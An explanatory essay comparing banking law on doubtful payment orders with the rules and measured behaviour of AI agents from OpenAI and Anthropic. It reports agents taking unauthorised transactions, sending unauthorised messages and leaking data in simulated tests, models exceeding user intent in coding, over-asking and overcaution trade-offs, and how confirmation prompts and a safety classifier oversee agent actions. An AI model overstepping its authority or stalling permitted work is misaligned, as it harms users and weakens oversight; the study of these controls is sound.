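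In a 1989 case, one judge set the threshold for a bank's suspicion at a "serious or real possibility" of fraud, even if fraud isn't probable. Another judge listed factors that might affect how much checking a bank should do, including the amount, the urgency of the transfer, anything unusual about it, and how easily the bank can make enquiries. These are close to the stakes, the harm from delay, the chance of error and the difficulty of asking. So the law weighs these factors when an order's authority is in doubt, though not when a customer personally gives a clear order.

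Banks and customers can agree on different rules. Barclays' terms allowed but did not require it to decline an instruction that was unclear or that it reasonably connected with fraud. The police told the bank on 16 March 2018 that fraudsters had compromised Mrs Philipp's account, and three days later it refused to send another £250,000. The Supreme Court said that without this term, she might have been able to sue over a refusal that cost her money.

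#### After the payment

One part of Mrs Philipp's claim survived. She told Barclays about the fraud on 27 March, but the bank didn't try to recall the money until 31 May, and by then it couldn't get any back. The court thought an earlier attempt would probably have failed too, but allowed her to argue that the bank should have asked whether she wanted it to try.

The court rejected the idea that Barclays should have tried to reverse the payments before 27 March, because Mrs Philipp still wanted them to go through and so the bank had no authority to do so. The same rule seems sensible for an assistant that begins to doubt something it has already done. It should tell the user immediately and offer to undo the action, since undoing it without asking could add a second mistake.

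### Delays and warnings

Before the UK changed its rules, a bank could warn a customer about a possible fraud but generally had to make the payment if the customer insisted (Evans and Patel, 2024, *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*). Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to hold certain payments while they investigate.

A UK bank may delay a payment only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must have those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It must also need more time to question the customer or a relevant third party, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA (2024), puts the maximum delay at four business days. FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to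 take effect on 30 October* (2024) adds that the delay can last only as long as the bank needs to decide whether to pay, and that the rules cover how it should tell the payer. The FCA made clear when it consulted on its guidance that banks don't have to use this power.

A rule like this might not have saved Mrs Philipp's money. The police contacted Barclays three days after the second payment, too late to justify a delay, so the bank would have needed to become suspicious on its own. But a police officer had visited the couple to warn them as early as 5 March. If Barclays had held the payments and called the police, it might have received a much more useful answer than it got from Mrs Philipp.

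UK banks also use a much quicker check, called Confirmation of Payee. The payer enters the name of the person or business they want to pay, and the bank compares it with the name on the receiving account. If the names don't match, the payer sees a warning and can correct the details, cancel or carry on. This is useful because UK payment rules generally treat a payment as correct if it goes to the account number the customer gave, even if the customer mistyped it.

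The name check works well for slips because it gives the payer a new fact while they can still act on it, and it takes only seconds. It wouldn't have helped Mrs Philipp, who gave the names of the companies that held the accounts. A delay is more suitable when the payer has believed a lie, because asking the same person again may produce the same wrong answer.

### From banks to AI assistants

Courts decide who should pay for a loss, which is a different question from what the agent should have done. Suppose a human agent reads "31 April" as 30 April, sends the 400 reminders and causes a $2,000 loss. If that reading was honest and reasonable, the agent may owe nothing, and the user has to bear the loss. Asking first would still have been the better choice, at a cost of $5. Under Goff's remarks, an agent who could easily have asked may lose this protection, so the two questions have the same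 answer more often, but not always.

In October 2024 the UK began requiring banks to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud, although the scheme doesn't cover international payments like Mrs Philipp's. The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost equally. A refund helps the victim, but the fraudster still has the money. Refunds can prevent losses only indirectly, by giving banks a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments.

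An AI assistant has no money and nobody can sue it, so the threat of liability can't make it careful the way it might make a broker careful. That pressure has to fall on the companies that build or use it. The cases are still useful because they show what judges thought a reasonable agent would do, though some of their reasoning applies to AI assistants better than the rest.

The law's approach to unclear orders applies well to AI assistants. An assistant in a chat can ask a question more easily than any agent in these cases could, so it has less excuse for guessing silently about something important. The condition "if time permits" is harder to meet for an agent that works while its user is asleep.

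The rule about clear orders is a worse fit. Banks handle a huge number of payments, and customers rely on them to pay promptly without asking what the money is for. An older case accepted that a bank doesn't have to be an "amateur detective". But an assistant that prepares reminders has to read the invoices anyway, and its user would probably expect it to mention that the dates don't match. The assistant can also ask a short question without refusing the instruction. If the user understands the problem and repeats the instruction, the assistant has much better grounds for treating the decision as theirs, at least where the action is lawful and only the user is likely to suffer.

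In the case over Weiss's telegram, the court let the seller enforce the contract even though Weiss had meant something else. If courts treat AI agents the same way, a user may have to pay for goods they never meant to order, even if the assistant explains the mistake afterwards. An agent should therefore be slow to assume that it can reverse a purchase, because the seller may have to agree.

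## The rules OpenAI and Anthropic have written for their models

Nobody can sue an AI assistant, so the companies that build them have to decide how careful they should be. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its published rules the Model Spec. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. Both companies train their models on these documents, and both admit that the models fall short of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that when OpenAI released the newest version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, it said its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

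### From asking to stating assumptions

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, released with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), set different defaults for interactive and programmatic use. In conversation with a person, the model was supposed to ask rather than guess when a request was noticeably unclear. When the output went straight into another program, which might expect a date and be unable to use a question, the model was supposed to answer without asking.

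By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wanted models in a live conversation to usually go ahead, state any important assumption and invite a correction, instead of asking questions first as it had previously wanted. The exception was a task where a wrong assumption would do too much harm, such as an unclear job for a model that controls a web browser. Much like LookOut, models were to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user.

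That exception became more important as OpenAI's models started to act for their users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added principles on the limits of an agent's authority and on side effects in September 2025. It also clarified how models should handle mistaken instructions. In August 2026 it revised its guidance on requests with false or unsupported premises, which would include a request for a reminder that payment is due on 31 April.

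### What OpenAI tells a model to do about a suspected mistake

When the user's intent is unclear, the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if they can. A robust answer works whichever meaning the user had in mind. For example, if the user could mean a payment deadline of 30 April or 31 May, a reminder that says "payment is due on the date shown on your invoice" is correct either way, as long as the invoices are right. Writing 30 April in a draft is a safe guess, because the user can easily change it. The spec also tells agents that are unsure what the user wants to minimise the irreversible harm they expect a misunderstanding to cause.

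OpenAI had a stricter rule for apparent mistakes. It named three situations that call for special care:

- The instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want.
- The user may have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not" or giving contradictory information.
- It isn't clear where the instruction came from, as when the user pastes in text they haven't read carefully.

In all three, the model should lean towards asking before it takes any action that could do harm. It can correct an obvious mistake in a draft, such as the date 31 April, without asking, but it should check before it sends the draft to 400 people.

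In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also included suspected mistakes among the instructions that don't apply, and told models to typically ignore them. If an agent read only that part and thought "customers who have paid" was missing a "not", it might discard the instruction and email the customers who haven't paid. The rule about costly actions should prevent this, because even an agent with good reason to distrust the user's wording has to check its own version before sending anything.

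One of OpenAI's examples shows how a model can carry out most of a request while asking about the doubtful part. A user asks for an email summarising an article about productivity and pastes in the text. The last line is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN", meaning Social Security numbers, and forward any matches to an outside address. In the approved response, the assistant drafts the summary, asks whether the user really wants the search, and promises to send nothing unless they ask again, so no harm is done if the user overlooks the question.

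OpenAI also wanted models to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person. That assumption supports reading "31 April" as 30 April, but it doesn't make the guess safe enough to send to 400 customers.

An agent might also misread the date by deciding that nobody would really bill a customer for 31 April, so the task must be a test and the emails won't reach anyone. OpenAI told models to treat side effects as real unless somebody explicitly tells them otherwise, even in what seems to be a simulation, and it kept that rule in the 2026 version. An agent that follows the rule can still consider that the user may be testing billing software, but it can't use that possibility as a reason to send the emails.

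### Agreeing on limits before the work starts

An agent that raises every doubt as it comes up will interrupt its user constantly. OpenAI tried to reduce these interruptions by having the agent and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend or access, and when it has to stop and ask. The agent has to stay within these limits even if it thinks the user would benefit from something outside them, though it can ask for a broader scope.

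Sometimes the product sets the scope. If a user has told a coding assistant to apply its changes automatically, it can edit the code without asking each time. For a less predictable job, the agent can propose a scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, hotel and transfers it plans to arrange, says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and suggests a total budget of $4,000. The user hadn't mentioned a budget or non-stop flights, so by answering one question, the user can settle both and give the assistant permission to spend money.

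OpenAI suggested recording scopes in a form that software can check, with entries for the tools the agent may use, the latest time it may act and the most it may spend. This could help with overconfidence, because an agent that is wrongly sure it should buy a $6,000 flight still can't if the payment software enforces a $4,000 limit. Every scope must also expire, after which the agent has to stop until the user confirms a new one.

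A spending limit wouldn't catch the mistaken date of 31 April, though, because 400 emails cost almost nothing to send. Reading the plan back to the user might catch it, if the agent wrote "I'll email 400 customers that payment is due on 31 April." But the user has already overlooked the mistake once, and the agent may not have opened the invoices by then. A better scope for this job would require the agent to pause if the invoices show a different date.

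OpenAI warned against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, which could train them to approve everything. Shi and DiFranzo feared the same habit. This risk makes the rule about high-stakes actions harder to follow, because an agent can't ask whenever it is unsure.

### Choosing a version that someone can undo

Within its scope, an agent should cause as few side effects as possible, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI preferred actions the agent can easily reverse over ones the user would have to reverse. If an action can't be undone, the agent should take precautions, such as making a backup, doing a trial run, or recording what it did and how to limit the damage.

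Not all of these precautions help with a mistaken instruction. Backing up the customer list, for example, can't undo a sent email. A trial run is more useful, because the agent can generate all 400 messages without sending them and show the user a few. The user then sees the date in an email, where a mistake may be easier to spot than in their own instruction.

OpenAI's main example is a user who asks an assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete six months of old promotional emails. In the approved response, the assistant proposes a safer plan, which is to show the user a list before unsubscribing them from anything and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. It then asks whether this sounds good.

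The user hasn't made an obvious mistake, and the instruction is fairly clear. But the assistant could easily misjudge which newsletters the user reads, so the list is worthwhile. The question about archiving is harder to justify. Archiving is reversible, so the assistant could do it immediately, say so, and offer to delete the emails later. Asking first delays a harmless step and adds to the repeated confirmations that OpenAI warned about. The assistant does have to mention the substitution, since archiving won't help a user who wants to free up storage, but it could do so after archiving the emails.

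### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the plausible meanings where it can. It should also check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their request after some thought, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed.

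OpenAI's rules also cover instructions that contain no error. One of its examples is a user who might later regret sending an angry email, even though the email says exactly what they want it to say. OpenAI lets the model point out what the user may have overlooked but doesn't let it decide for them. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The same reasoning counts against silently changing 31 April to 30 April.

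The revision also covers information from earlier conversations, files and tools. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that if something is unclear or sensitive, or the action would be expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of quietly deciding. In one example, an agent with permission to pay a user's bills automatically asks before paying a bill whose bank details have changed.

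This is a good place to pause, because changed bank details are a common sign of fraud and most bills won't trigger the question. The user's general permission to pay bills doesn't show that they would want to pay this account. But the case is easy, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would be a bill from the usual account that is 30% higher than last month's, which could be due to a mistake or a cold winter.

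Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had reduced the authority of its rule on side effects. In the 2025 version, it was a "root" rule, which users and developers couldn't override. It is now a "user-level" rule, which they can override explicitly. This could matter a lot for an agent whose developer has told it never to ask questions.

### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic generally prefers to develop Claude's values and judgment rather than give it strict rules. Rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly where they don't fit can do harm. Anthropic accepts that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks firm rules make most sense when mistakes are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, or when individual judgment may not be reliable enough.

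It also warns that a model may learn more from a narrow rule than the rule itself. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't benefit the user, Claude might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about helping people. Similarly, a model trained to confirm every action could plausibly learn to ask questions to avoid blame, even when it could easily look up the answers.

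Anthropic says unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe and treats the risks of too much caution as being as real as the risks of harm. An agent therefore needs a reason to pause. In the LookOut comparison, this means c is always more than zero, even if nothing bad happens while the agent waits.

Two of Anthropic's examples involve software bugs. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still do it the user's way. If Claude notices other bugs while it works, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The user has already chosen how to fix the first bug but may not know there is a choice to make about the others. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Philipp v Barclays*, where the bank had nothing to tell its customer that she didn't already know.

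The first example covers a user who wants blunter reminders than Claude would recommend, and the second covers an invoice that lists the wrong amount. Claude should mention the wrong amount, but the user didn't ask it to correct the accounts. The 31 April date falls between the two, because it is part of the task and Claude has to write something. Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and otherwise to look for the most plausible reading. Whether the date is genuinely ambiguous probably depends on what the invoices show.

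Anthropic also asks Claude to consider what a conscientious and competent professional would do in its position. That professional tells a client when a plan looks mistaken but leaves the decision to them, stays within the authority they've been given, and is honest about what they did. An accountant who changed a client's due date without telling them would fall short of this standard even if the new date was right.

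#### Long tasks

When Claude is working alone on a long task, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. Anthropic wants it to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as sending someone a question while it continues with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. But it should be especially careful before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile.

This is close to the LookOut comparison, but without numbers. Making a choice clear raises f, the chance that somebody notices it in time, and making it reversible raises r, the share of the damage they can undo.

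Anthropic prefers Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task rather than abandon the task midway, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting. An agent that moves half of a company's customer records to a new system and then stops to ask a question may leave both systems unusable. The reminders are different, because each email stands alone. If Claude discovers after 200 emails that the real date is 31 May, it should stop, since every further message misleads another customer. But if it noticed the problem at the start, it should have raised it before sending any emails.

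### When developers tell an agent to keep going

OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide (2025) includes a sample instruction that developers can give an agent when they want it to work more independently. Under this instruction, the agent should never hand a task back to the user because of uncertainty. It should choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and document it for the user afterwards. It shouldn't ask the user to confirm assumptions, because it can always adjust later.

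The sample instruction recommends acting first and adding a note afterwards, while the Model Spec tells models to lean towards asking about a suspected mistake before an action with serious consequences. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the sample instruction assumes that the agent can adjust later. That is usually true of code under version control, but not of a sent email.

The guide also describes how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, told GPT-5 that it could make changes without asking first because the user would see them as proposals and could reject them. This is flag-and-proceed in an agentic setting, and it works because the editor guarantees that the user sees the changes.

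OpenAI intended persistence to vary by tool. Elsewhere in the guide, it advises developers to define which actions are safe and when the agent should return to the user. A shopping agent should need much less uncertainty to ask before using its payment tool than before using its search tool. The same goes for a coding agent deleting a file compared with searching through text. These are LookOut's thresholds, set for each tool by the person who knows what it can do.

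The guide and the Spec are therefore compatible if the developer follows both pieces of advice. But a developer might copy the sample instruction into an agent that sends email or makes payments and leave out the separate thresholds. The agent would then be under orders not to ask, for a reason that no longer holds.

Under the October 2025 version of the Spec, a developer's order to "never ask for confirmation" should not have overridden OpenAI's rules about suspected mistakes and side effects. Both rules had root authority, so developers couldn't switch them off. The rule on side effects now has only user-level authority, so the order may override at least that rule. Mowshowitz was sad to see the change. He adds that, according to Opus, one of Anthropic's models, it made no practical difference because of what users could already do.

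Even under the new arrangement, the model has to work out what the developer meant. Someone who writes "you can always adjust later" is evidently thinking of work that the agent can adjust, so it would be strange to read that as permission to send 400 emails with a doubtful date. A developer who wants emails sent without confirmation can say so, and ideally would also say what the agent should do if the details seem inconsistent.

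The wording of these instructions also needs regular review. By July 2026, OpenAI had separate guides for eight models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). An instruction that stopped one model from asking too many questions could make a more independent model reckless.

### The 31 April reminder under both sets of rules

Neither company discusses an impossible due date, but their rules can be applied to it fairly easily:

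| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The user will read a draft | Write 30 April and state the assumption | Write 30 April and point it out |
| An agent is about to send 400 emails and the user is available | Ask before sending | Ask before sending, and do other work in the meantime |
| The user is away and the reminder is useless tomorrow | Probably hold the emails, or find wording that avoids the date | Weigh the cost of waiting against the harm from a wrong date |
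| The date is in code that the user can restore | Make the change and report it | Make the change and report it |
| The user confirms that they want 31 April | Use it | Voice any concern, then use it |

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on nearly all of this. They allow the model to guess when the user can correct it, and they want it to ask before taking an action that is hard to undo. They also leave the final decision to the user.

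The clearest difference is in the third row. OpenAI told agents to minimise the irreversible costs of a *misunderstanding*. If the reminder never goes out, the cost comes from the delay, which that sentence doesn't mention. An agent that applied it literally would hold the emails, which would be the wrong choice with the invented figures from the LookOut comparison, where waiting costs $800 and sending costs $600 on average. Anthropic counts the time lost to waiting, so Claude could decide either way. This flexibility helps if Claude estimates the costs well, but if it is overconfident about the date, a firm preference for holding the emails would protect the customers better.

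The agent may be able to avoid the choice. If it replaces the date with "the due date shown on your invoice", it can send a useful reminder on time without telling anyone to pay on the wrong day. This is a robust answer in OpenAI's sense, and Anthropic's professional would probably think of it too. The agent still needs to report the change, because the user didn't approve it. It also needs to check that the invoices show a due date and that the user wasn't announcing a new one.

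A chat assistant can run into the same problem if another program automatically mails its drafts. The 2024 Spec would have had the model answer without asking, because the use was programmatic. Under the later rules, the assistant should consider what happens to its output, but it may not know. If the developer hasn't said that the text goes straight to customers, the assistant will reasonably write 30 April and add a note for the user. The note might then go out to all 400 customers in the email.

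Neither company gives a figure for the cost at which a model should ask. OpenAI refers to "potentially costly" and "trivial" actions and leaves the cases in between to the model. In the invented example used earlier, a wrong date loses $5 per customer. With a 30% chance of error, sending the emails costs an average of $1.50 per customer, while one question costs $5. The agent should therefore send three reminders on its best guess but ask before sending four. No general rulebook could set that number, because it depends on the business, but the user or developer could include one in the agent's scope so that the agent wouldn't have to guess what counts as costly.

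## ChatGPT agent and Claude Code: two ways of stopping for the user

An agent doesn't have to judge which actions could have serious consequences if someone has already listed the ones that need the user's approval. OpenAI took this approach with its first agents that could use a web browser. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also has approval prompts, and Claude stops on its own when it thinks it needs to ask something. Stops triggered by the type of action don't depend on the model noticing a reason to stop, as Claude's own questions do.

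### Operator's confirmations

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It looked at screenshots of a web browser and used a cursor and keyboard to order groceries, book tickets or manage email. To decide where Operator should stop, OpenAI went through the tasks people might give it and the actions each would involve, and sorted them by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with it, Operator had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It was supposed to refuse some tasks, such as buying shares.

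The software developer Simon Willison quoted part of Operator's instructions in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. OpenAI instructed Operator to ask the user just before the final step of any task with outside effects, including moving a file or editing data, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Operator therefore finished its preparation before asking, much as in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's commitment pause.

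OpenAI tested the model without these safeguards on 100 tasks like the ones it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could easily have fixed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: the model emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and twice removed labels from a batch of emails.

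OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the finished model asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. Because these figures are so close, OpenAI may have counted a mistake as prevented whenever the model asked. If so, the estimate assumes that users read every confirmation and spot every mistake.

That assumption is most reasonable when the agent made the mistake. A user who wanted a medication reminder on Wednesday has a fair chance of noticing that Operator is about to set it for Thursday. But if the user typed the wrong day, the confirmation only shows them the same wrong day again.

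OpenAI's sample questions don't include anything that might reveal a mistake in the instruction. In one, Operator selects all the emails with a certain label, says it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed. Mrs Philipp twice said yes when Barclays asked her a similar question.

For sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email, OpenAI added a "watch mode" that paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This made users more likely to catch a mistake in time, but they had to sit and watch the agent work. Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, noted early reports that Operator also saved users less time because it often asked for verification or clarification, sometimes several times.

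### From a fixed list to written policies

OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025 and then replaced it with ChatGPT agent, which could also write code and do long research tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the same basic arrangement, in which the agent asked before actions that affected the outside world and used watch mode when the user had logged in to an email or bank account.

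The table shows how often each model asked when OpenAI's policy required it to:

| Model | Most actions | High-stakes messages | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | – | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
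| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 99% | 98% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. When OpenAI tested all three 2025 agents together, the original Operator scored 90.8%, the o3 version 92.1% and ChatGPT agent 91.0%. OpenAI thought flaws in the test made the last figure too low, and it introduced a new version in 2026. Even so, the models were consistently more reliable about payments and important messages, where reliability matters most, than about other actions. At a rate of 98%, a model still makes one payment in fifty without asking.

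These rates count only missed confirmations, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists needless requests for confirmation among deceptive behaviours, but it tracks them in simulated ChatGPT conversations rather than in the computer-use test.

Confirmation rates are also a poor guide to whether a model will question a doubtful instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the model asks for less guidance than earlier ones, yet it confirmed general actions as often as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 scored about the same, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. A model can fill more gaps in an instruction without asking and still ask before every payment.

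#### Letting developers decide

Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained one confirmation policy into each model. It trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written policy supplied with each task. OpenAI writes the rules for high-risk actions on its platform, and developers can write their own rules for the rest. Using a written policy lets OpenAI correct a bad rule quickly. OpenAI also presented this as a way for developers to allow for different levels of risk. When it introduced the system in March 2026, OpenAI chose not to let users adjust the policy yet.

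Developers can now set thresholds that a general rulebook couldn't include, such as requiring the agent to ask before any batch of four or more reminders.

#### What the policy prevents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, goes beyond counting questions and measures how often tasks went wrong. OpenAI put several models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. It made the tasks difficult on purpose, with ambiguous instructions, files or records that resembled each other, and complicated permissions. A safe way to finish always existed. The models did each set of tasks with and without the confirmation policy:

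| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths, which is good evidence that fixed stops work where a rule clearly applies. It reduced unauthorised messages much less, perhaps because it requires approval for only some messages.

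Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it. At least in these tests, then, a more careful model helped more than a list of required confirmations, and the list added little once the model was careful. But OpenAI reports only the outcomes. Astra may have asked more questions, looked things up, or chosen the right record more often. OpenAI also doesn't report how many extra questions the policy caused, so readers can't weigh the accidents it prevented against the user's time.

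A user might tell an agent to email 400 customers that their payment is due on 31 April, a date that doesn't exist. The tests probably wouldn't have caught this mistake, because the user authorised the emails, and they go to the right people and contain the date the user gave.

### When Claude chooses to stop

Claude Code writes and edits software, runs commands and tests the results. When Anthropic studied how people used it in early 2026, by default it asked for approval before each action. These permission prompts were fixed stops, like Operator's confirmations, but they came far more often because they covered routine commands and file edits. In plan mode, Claude first presents a plan and waits for the user to accept or reject it. Claude can also interrupt its work to ask a question.

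Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined these questions in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. It also examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from agents that other companies had built on Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude read and classify the records and couldn't check the underlying data by hand.

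On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Users interrupted more on complex tasks too, but their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain.

That may be true, but a complex task also contains more decisions, which give Claude more chances to ask. If a task has ten times as many decisions and Claude asks twice as many questions, it asks fewer questions per decision. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode might affect the results.

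#### Why Claude stopped

Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. Another 21% were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify vague or incomplete requests, 12% to ask for a password or other access, and 11% to get approval before acting.

None of these categories covers an instruction that looked wrong. The closest is about missing details, though the list isn't exhaustive and Claude may have classified some contradictory requests as vague. If Claude often stopped to tell users that they had probably made a mistake, that would presumably have appeared as a common reason. The study can't show whether users seldom make mistakes that Claude can recognise, or whether Claude usually fixes them, mentions them without stopping, or misses them.

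Users most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context it lacked or to correct it (32% of interruptions). Claude could probably have avoided some of these interruptions by asking earlier, but in other cases it had no way to know that anything was missing.

The study also didn't measure whether Claude's questions were useful. Asking which of two approaches the user prefers might prevent an hour of wasted work, or it might annoy a user who would have been happy with either. To find out, researchers would have to run the same task with and without the question and compare the results.

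#### How experienced users supervise it

People changed how they supervised Claude Code as they got used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users who had completed around ten sessions. (A turn is the period between Claude starting work and stopping.)

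Anthropic explains this as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction no matter who was supervising. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people discovering the setting.

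This way of working suits code because a user who sees Claude edit the wrong file can stop it and restore the file, and can test the result before anybody else relies on it. It doesn't suit the 400 reminders, because an agent could send them in seconds and even an attentive user would probably notice the wrong date only after most of the emails had gone.

The users who delegate the most may also be good at noticing errors. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as experts in their task set off about 12 actions per prompt, compared with about five for novices. The classifier's rating was based partly on users correcting Claude, rather than Claude correcting them.

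In the same data, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A due date or a list of recipients is part of what to do, so a mistake in one is likely to go unnoticed. If Claude generally leaves those decisions to the user, it has less reason to question them, and it may take ten actions based on the mistake before the user writes again.

#### How many actions are irreversible

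Only 0.8% of tool calls from agents built by other companies appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. Anthropic also found that about 80% of calls came from agents with some safeguard and that 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring than it looks because it counts individual actions, not whole tasks. Suppose an agent reads invoices, matches customers and drafts text in 124 steps, then sends one email. Only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but every task ends with one. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits, and this probably lowers the share further.

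The 0.8% figure does suggest that an agent can ask before every irreversible action and still ask only about once in 125 actions. Recognising those actions is difficult, especially when the effect of a command depends on something the agent hasn't checked.

People were also less involved in complex tasks, partly because nobody wants to approve every step of a long job. They had some part in 67% of the tool calls on those tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. In another of Anthropic's examples, a group of agents automatically sent meeting reminders. Claude rated the agents 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk. That seems fair for a typical reminder, but the rating reflects the kind of action and doesn't account for the added harm of sending the wrong date.

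### What happens when people approve everything

Permission prompts help only if users read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful user would also have accepted nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone can't show how many people were paying attention.

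In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command.

Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Shi and DiFranzo had warned that constant requests would produce this kind of habit. The testers may have been more careless than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but a decline within a single session is harder to explain that way.

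Outside the experiment, many users avoided the prompts. About a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks. As of June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Stopping too often can therefore protect users less than stopping rarely, because users turn the stops off.

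Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains many choices, so it is more likely to include something the user dislikes. Either way, a plan describes the work in terms of what the user wants, and the user sees it before Claude has built anything on a mistake. A user can spot a mistake in "email the 388 customers who have paid" much more easily than in the database query that selects them.

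### Auto mode: a second model gives the approval

Anthropic responded to these habits by having software review most actions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps.

In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that checks whether each one is safe and authorised by the user. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

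The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to the 1,053 testers, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. It caught 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, so adding human approval to the classifier would have prevented very little more.

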